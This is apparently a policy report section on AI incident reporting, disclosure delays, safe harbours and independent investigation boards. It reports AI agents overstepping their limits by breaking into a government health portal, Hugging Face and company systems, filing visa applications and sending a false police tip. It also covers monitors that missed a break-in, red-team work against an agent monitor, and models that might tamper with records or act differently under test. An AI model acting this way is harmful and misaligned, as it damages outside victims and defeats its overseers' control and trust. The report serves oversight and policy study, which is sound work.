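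The public will see little of what companies do report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### How the incidents of 2026 became known

The public learned of most incidents because a company searched its own records and decided to publish, or because someone else forced it to disclose them, and the delays were long.

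| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |
| An Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

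The Australian case is the best documented, because a senator asked for the government's correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

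Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent was running on an internal model without the safeguards of public products. OpenAI discovered the breach only when it looked back through billions of training and evaluation runs. About four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't hear about it for nine days.

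Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

Albanese told the public about the breach 96 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it after 54 days, and OpenAI sent the email 29 days later, 13 days before the speech. If Australia had had a 72-hour deadline that covered the event, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because such deadlines normally start when the company discovers an incident. A company could therefore postpone its obligations by not looking for incidents, so reporting deadlines need to come with a duty to monitor.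 Australia largely controlled the last 13 days and could have saved some of them by giving AI companies an emergency contact.

Google was slower to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic's October disclosure covered less serious events. The visa applications were all incomplete. Anthropic's models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a payment or an access token, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description in a murder case. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that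 Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

The police were more concerned about the tip than Anthropic was, and criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the police are better placed than an AI company to judge how close this one came to doing either. If developers alone decide which events are serious enough to report, some recipients will never get to give their view.

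As with airlines, the AI companies that search hardest for incidents can appear the most dangerous. Anthropic searched 481 million records to find the four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and a rival that had not searched its records would have had no incidents to announce.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

Anthropic told the White House about the visa applications and other cases on 9 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump had recently set up to supervise AI, replied the same day that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce the demand or punish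 companies that ignored it. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

The statement did not define an incident either. Read literally, it would cover every wrong answer a chatbot gives a customer. A company that wanted to comply would have to guess which incidents the task force wanted reported.

The tone of the task force's statement may also discourage candour. Anthropic had found and reported the events itself, and the task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. It told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement and warned that it would not tolerate delay. The government had good reason to be annoyed, since a private company's software had been filing forms with the State Department. But a company lawyer who read the statement would probably advise engineers to write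 down as little as possible. Pilots were similarly wary of the FAA's reporting programme in 1975.

A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of its co-chairs, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance, which is more useful than the task force's statement because it defines what the agencies want to know about. The shipping company case would count as a control incident under their definition, whether or not anyone was hurt. So would unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders or movements of machinery. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving, because the main cause then lies elsewhere.

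The guidance advises companies to rehearse their response to incidents, keep evidence, and tell the affected parties, the government and the public. It also recommends a way for outsiders to report incidents to the developer. A website owner who notices strange traffic, for example, may be the first to know that an agent has escaped.

According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Of the three, NIST is closest to NASA's role in aviation, because it writes technical standards and does not punish companies. Developers would probably trust NIST more if the government promised not to pass their reports to prosecutors or the task force.

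These channels are still at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists sharing incident information as one of the areas that need more work. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, says that on 12 November the task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Such reports would help officials track misuse by criminals, but they would not cover what developers' own models do during testing.

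The United States has also proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). An AI agent that enters a foreign government's network could be mistaken for a deliberate attack, as the 1968 bomber crash at Thule might have been.

### Designs for a better system

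Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and health care. They describe any reporting system by seven choices:

- whether it aims at learning or accountability
- who reports to whom
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
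- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

Unlike NASA's aviation reporting system, California's AI law requires companies to identify themselves and report a few grave events to a state office. If this were the only reporting system, regulators would hear about AI disasters but get little information that could help prevent them.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no single group sees everything. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as mechanics and cabin crew. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reach the FAA's records. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff account for 7% of the total. In AI, an engineer may know why a model escaped, a testing partner may know how the test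 environment was set up, and the owner of the breached system may know what the model did there.

All four laws place the duty to report on companies, so managers and lawyers are likely to read a report before any official does. American pilots can write to NASA without asking their airline, but engineers at AI companies have no equivalent. California protects employees who blow the whistle on serious dangers, but that protection is for people who accuse their employer. It doesn't give engineers a way to admit their own mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to the internet.

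GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. Two would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, filling the gaps shown by the shipping company example. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular AI agent, because the victim of a break-in may see only unfamiliar traffic and not know which developer to complain to.

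Its fourth proposal is to specify which data developers must preserve. Missing records hampered the investigation of the Alaska Airlines blowout. AI companies could keep better records, since they can log everything an agent does, but they must decide to keep the log before they know which of billions of runs will matter. The other three proposals are independent investigation of serious cases, trials of safe harbours, and plans to fix each failure, with checks that companies carry them out. The last would address the kind of inaction that preceded the Washington collision.

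An earlier proposal, *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), borrows from aviation, nuclear power and the rules for biological research that others could misuse. Companies would define in advance which events count as incidents and notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency would help to contain the incident, and the companies would then improve their defences. Companies can report an incident within a day but can rarely explain it by then, so this system would work only if officials accepted incomplete first reports. Waiting for a complete report can cause long delays, as when OpenAI told Australia nothing for a month.

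### The case for a safe harbour

The details that make an incident report useful could also help a regulator, a prosecutor or a plaintiff, so GovAI wants to test limits on how these parties may use the report.

The FAA's protections for pilots provide a model. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday that its agent entered the shipping company's computers the week before, and files a full report on Wednesday. Under a similar rule, the regulator could not use the report as evidence and would not fine the developer for an honest mistake. The shipping company could still sue, using its own server logs. A developer that had known about the break-in for a month, or had switched off a monitor to save money, could still be fined.

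Only a legislature can stop the shipping company from demanding the report in court, whatever a regulator promises. Congress has done this for the NTSB's conclusions and for hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks, but by mid-November 2026 it was close to expiring. Congress wrote that law to help companies warn each other about attackers, so it probably would not protect a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

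A safe harbour might deprive victims of evidence. Protecting the report but leaving the underlying logs open to the courts would largely address this problem. Victims could still prove what happened, though they would not have the company's own analysis of its mistakes.

A second difficulty is that AI companies may currently face little threat of punishment. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American law on computer crime requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access. If an agent breaks in without instructions, it may be impossible to name a guilty person. Pilots value the FAA's waiver because the FAA can suspend their licences. A developer that faces no penalty for staying silent gains little from a promise of leniency for reporting, and it may worry more about publicity or losing a customer.

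A safe harbour would therefore probably work best alongside a legal duty to report and a serious penalty for concealment, so that companies have a reason to report and less to fear from doing so. Experience in aviation supports protecting individuals who report. It is uncertain whether large companies with teams of lawyers would respond in the same way, so GovAI's idea of starting with trials is sensible.

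### Secrets, security and the volume of reports

Incident reports can reveal commercial secrets. The Medicare breach involved a model that OpenAI used only internally, and rivals could learn from a detailed account of such an incident what the company was building and how well it worked. This is a good reason to keep reports confidential but a weak reason not to report at all, because regulators already handle trade secrets from chemical plants and aircraft makers.

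Security is a stronger reason to limit what the public sees. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October disclosure, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also withheld some details. A government agency could receive the full version immediately and publish the lessons once the organisations had repaired their systems. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal notices to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and officials. The two can have different rules about who sees what.

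A low threshold could also produce more reports than anyone could read. Suppose a developer runs a billion agent tasks a year, and the agent takes a small unauthorised step in one of every 10,000. That company alone would have 100,000 events to report, more than NASA received from all of American aviation in 2017. In English hospitals, reports arrived faster than people could investigate them.

But the problem is easier to manage for AI events than for pilots' mistakes, because one fault in a model or a test environment can cause thousands of nearly identical events. The developer could write one full report on each new kind of event, then state how often it happened and in how many runs. Laboratories seldom have that second number, but an AI company can count every run. It could tell a regulator that agents tried to leave a test environment in, say, 30 of 3 million runs, and whether the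 next model did so more often.

Such rates would still depend on how well the company's monitors work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rate could fall because the model improved or because it began to fail in ways the monitors missed. Regulators would have to test the monitors, for example by planting known failures and checking how many the company found.

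Incident reporting doesn't work well without an agreed definition of an incident. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that a definition that is too narrow will miss threats, while one that is too broad will waste investigators' time. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one incident, because they probably had a common cause, or as 20, because the State Department received 20 forms.

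GAO advised laboratories to begin with a low reporting threshold, and that advice applies at least as well to AI. The threshold for urgent notice could be higher, and regulators could adjust either threshold as reports accumulated. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale for future work. Until they publish one, each developer will decide what counts as minor.

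## Who investigates and oversees AI research

After a plane crash in the United States, the NTSB investigates whether or not the airline wants it to. No American agency has that job for AI, so a developer can usually decide whether outsiders examine an incident, what they see and what they may publish.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible.

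### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models could become dangerous, and Redwood works on keeping such models under control. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist did the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's premises, took no payment from the company and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which record a model's actions and written reasoning.

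The independent firms' report on the Hugging Face break-in came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI traced the break-in to its models. It was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was 37 pages (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The Chemical Safety Board took at least a year to produce each report it issued in fiscal 2025, but it had much more to explain.

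Judged by the same five standards as the NTSB, the inquiry did well on payment and poorly on scope and evidence.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. Yet Forlini reports that the events leading to the break-in began in May, and that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the tests. Outsiders therefore studied the models' behavior and left OpenAI to examine its own conduct, much like a crash inquiry that could examine the pilots but not the airline's training or maintenance.

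OpenAI also held all the evidence. The investigators could ask for data, which OpenAI's staff collected during a busy period, but they had no power to demand it. A model may also be able to tamper with the records of an incident, which an aircraft cannot do to its flight recorder. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

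OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether important material was missing. They reported that, except where the text said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore tell roughly where important material is missing, but they have to trust the investigators about what it contained.

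The investigators published the report themselves, and they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. When the Baker panel examined BP's refineries, BP could comment only on factual accuracy. That rule is safer because a change of emphasis can soften a finding without making it false.

METR took no money from OpenAI, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. A subtler conflict remains because METR depends on companies for the access it needs to do this kind of work. It had also published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 26 June, less than two weeks before the attack began. If that evaluation had missed a warning sign, it would have been awkward for METR to say so.

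### Precedent or public relations

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating misaligned behaviour, and thought it very valuable that OpenAI had brought in outside researchers so early. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to give outsiders access, and few companies in any industry would hand over a thousand raw records within weeks of an embarrassing failure.

Critics replied that an inquiry is not independent if the company can shape it. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *The Guardian* that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises their article. Other critics praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

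In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) attacks METR's independence more directly. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants.

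There is no evidence that these ties changed any finding about the Hugging Face break-in, and the report was unflattering to OpenAI. The stronger objection is that, in a future case, a company that has had a worse incident or has more to hide can offer narrower terms or none.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had proposed a more ambitious kind of inquiry on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, companies would keep systematic records of cases in which AI agents act against people's intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such cases in a study published in May, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI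 gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Investigators would first establish what the model did, under what conditions and with which safeguards in place. They would ask whether the model deceived anyone, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addressed the cause or only the symptom.

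The Hugging Face inquiry dealt mainly with the first set of questions. It could do little to address the second set because earlier training incidents and OpenAI's remedies were outside its scope.

METR's list of the access required resembles what American air accident investigators already have.

| What METR wants AI investigators to be able to do | Nearest equivalent after a US air accident |
|---|---|
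| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Examine and test the wreckage, which the operator must preserve |
| Read complete transcripts or use the original test environment | Read the flight recorders and the operator's records |
| Interview staff | Question employees, with the power to subpoena witnesses |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Demand maintenance and manufacturing records |
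| Retrain a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | None |

The main difference is that the NTSB can compel cooperation, while METR has to ask for it. An airline that refused to hand over a flight recorder would be breaking the law, but an AI developer that declined to let METR run a model would suffer bad publicity at most.

AI investigators can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which accident investigators cannot do with a human crew. The results need careful interpretation, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Retraining the largest models is also expensive, so investigators would probably have to experiment on smaller ones and argue that the results carry over.

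METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner, as the Chemical Safety Board's early findings did at Longview.

Preparing material for outsiders can uncover incidents that an internal search missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic announced three break-ins by its models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic might have found it eventually anyway, but its first search had already ended.

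### Inquiries by Brussels and the US Senate

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act, does not have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, but the office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

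The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by 6 December, although some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, describe its requests for information as one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

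It is disputed whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested at the time. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubted in October that the Act covers this. Lawyers also disagree about whether developers must report such incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future ones. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report even that break-in. In a separate case, the RubyGems incident, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

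If the exemption holds, Europe's regulator will have little authority over the stage of development at which these break-ins happened. If it doesn't, the regulator can demand answers, but companies will have reason to volunteer nothing more because it could fine them.

In the US, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer 16 questions by 1 October, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter, as midian182 reports in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September and took evidence from METR's president, whose written testimony is *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Hearings put a company's answers on the public record, but senators have to rely on someone else to check those answers against a thousand transcripts.

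### Reviews, audits and embedded evaluators

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers takes place before anything has gone badly wrong, rather than in response to a particular incident. Reviewers and auditors check whether a company's safety claims are sound or whether it follows its own rules.

| Check | Voluntary for the company? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Yes | METR's conclusions, but not all the evidence behind them |
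| METR's November 2026 review of another section | Yes | METR's conclusions, and whether important evidence is missing |
| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | No | Nothing until the audits start in 2028 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Yes | No dated promise to publish findings |

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a published report that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the report's claim that the models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version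 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company that only wanted praise would not have allowed that to appear. But Anthropic could have stopped it, since it had the right to veto the review or redact any part, though it did neither. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight", so they could judge the argument but not check the underlying facts.

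The terms improved within weeks. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that the risk had been low. It added that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider could hardly have suggested this from the public report alone.

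One employee each from METR and Redwood also spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's monitors had already missed a break-in, so this test was probably more useful than checking whether a monitoring policy existed.

Illinois will be the first American state to make audits of AI developers compulsory. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can't cancel the audit to avoid a bad result. It will probably still choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so much of the audits' value will depend on what counts as independent.

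The White House accord is faster but weaker. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.

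In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready for auditing. Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on the existing tests only because its training taught it to pass them. An accountant can compare a company's books with an agreed standard, but an AI auditor would have to rely largely on personal judgement. Cotra would rather companies first published the evidence, so that others could debate it and standards could develop.

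Other evaluators want to be inside the companies all the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that outsiders have usually tested models just before release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the trouble arose much earlier. Apollo proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing this and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

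Embedded AI evaluators have a weaker position than bank supervisors. A bank cannot send its supervisors away, but Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Embedded evaluators would not, however, work for the company they evaluate, unlike the Boeing employees who certify designs for the FAA. They would be well placed to notice near misses that no law requires the company to report, and they could tell somebody outside if their contract allowed it.

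### The case for an investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside specialists such as METR. They point out that Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and several state attorneys general took an interest, but no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

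Three separate accounts of the break-in now exist, each written without all the evidence. Hugging Face published its analysis in July, with code and other evidence from its servers. OpenAI's report drew on the company's records and contained no code. The METR and Redwood team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. A board with legal powers could have compared the victim's logs with the developer's and resolved any contradictions.

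A board could also compare incidents across companies. Agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all hacked outsiders, and each developer has mostly investigated its own incidents. A board would be more likely than any one developer to notice if the same weakness in training or testing had led to several of them.

To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would limit the board's powers. Only defined events could start an investigation, which would have to be confined to the incident and not become a general search of the company. The law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a developer would not face several investigations of the same event.

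### The case against

Few people could do this work. METR evaluates models before release, reviews risk reports, tests monitoring systems and investigates incidents. The Decoder notes that METR also gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. A new board would have to hire from the same small group or work without such specialists. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly five times the Chemical Safety Board's yearly budget. But a government agency may not be able to match the industry's salaries. It may not even be able to fill its specialist posts, as the Chemical Safety Board found in 2025.

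Britain shows that a government can build some of this expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and in August it published a report on an incident in its own testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model went beyond its assignment in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so. It was candid about this, but it was investigating its own test. A country that wants an independent board should therefore keep it separate from the institute that runs the tests.

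Secrecy is a second difficulty. Investigators would need to see unreleased models, training data and unrepaired security flaws, which rivals and foreign governments would like to steal. An investigator's office can be an easier target than a developer's. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises, as the team at OpenAI did, reduces the risk of theft but leaves the evidence under the developer's control. A board could partly solve this if it had the legal right to copy what it needs and to seal the rest until it has finished.

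An AI board could not easily borrow experts from rival companies, as the NTSB does, because it could hardly invite Google's engineers to study an unreleased OpenAI model. It would have to rely more on the developer under investigation, or on nonprofits with the social ties that Gyges describes. Either could lead to capture, in which investigators come to see things as the industry does. Politicians can also cut the funding of a board that embarrasses their allies, and the White House has repeatedly tried to abolish the Chemical Safety Board. Long fixed terms for board members and funding from a levy on developers would help protect the board from political pressure. Rules against moving straight from the board to a developer would help prevent capture, but they would make recruitment even harder.

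Finally, AI models change before inquiries usually finish. METR's November review assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. The break-in that Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, METR was publishing its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. An investigation as long as the Chemical Safety Board's would often finish after people had stopped using the model involved.

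This objection is serious for findings about a particular model but much less so for findings about how people work, because replacing a model does not close a test environment's internet connection or repair a company's monitoring. A board could also start work before there is a settled science of AI risk, which Cotra thinks auditors should wait for, because explaining why one event happened is easier than determining whether a model is safe. It could publish the facts within weeks, as METR and Redwood did, and take longer to determine the causes.
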